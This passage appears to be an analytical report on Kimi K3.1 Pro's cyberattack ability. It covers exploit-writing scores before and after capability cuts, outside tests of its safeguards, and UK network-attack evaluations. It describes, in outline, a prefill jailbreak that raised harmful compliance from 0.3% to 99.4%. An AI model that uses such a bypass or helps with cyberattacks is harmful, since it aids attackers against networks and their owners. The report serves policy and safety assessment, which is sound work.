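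The company then compared versions of the model on an in-house test that involves writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
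| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the model's hacking skill evidently came from learning to program well, which a developer can't remove without making the product much less useful. This makes hacking skill harder to filter out than dangerous biology knowledge, more of which is in documents that a program can identify.

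Moonshot's cuts didn't test pre-training filtering, however. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it kept whatever K3 had learned in pre-training. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from extending the limits of what AI could do in cyberattacks, and on its own test the released model scored below DeepSeek's competing open-weight model.

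Outside tests since the release suggest the model remains capable and easy to misuse. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they started each of its answers with the same short text, as anyone with the weights can, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

In December the UK AI Security Institute compared K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had its safeguards switched off, while K3.1 Pro ran unmodified through an API. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither broke into the hardest network.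 The networks had no defenders, and so few attempts could easily miss modest differences between the models.

K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the institute's tasks, so the testers didn't need a jailbreak. It did refuse nearly all of FAR.AI's direct requests, but a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack when asked directly may still carry out the steps of one as an agent.

The institute didn't test exploit development, the skill Moonshot had measured, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the 81%. NIST, the US standards agency, had scored the earlier Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, a different test of that skill. Running K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would provide an outside check on the size of the improvement.

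In July the UK institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyberattack ability. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. If that gap persists, defenders have only a few months after the release of a closed model with strong safeguards to prepare for an open-weight model with similar abilities, whose safeguards anyone can remove.
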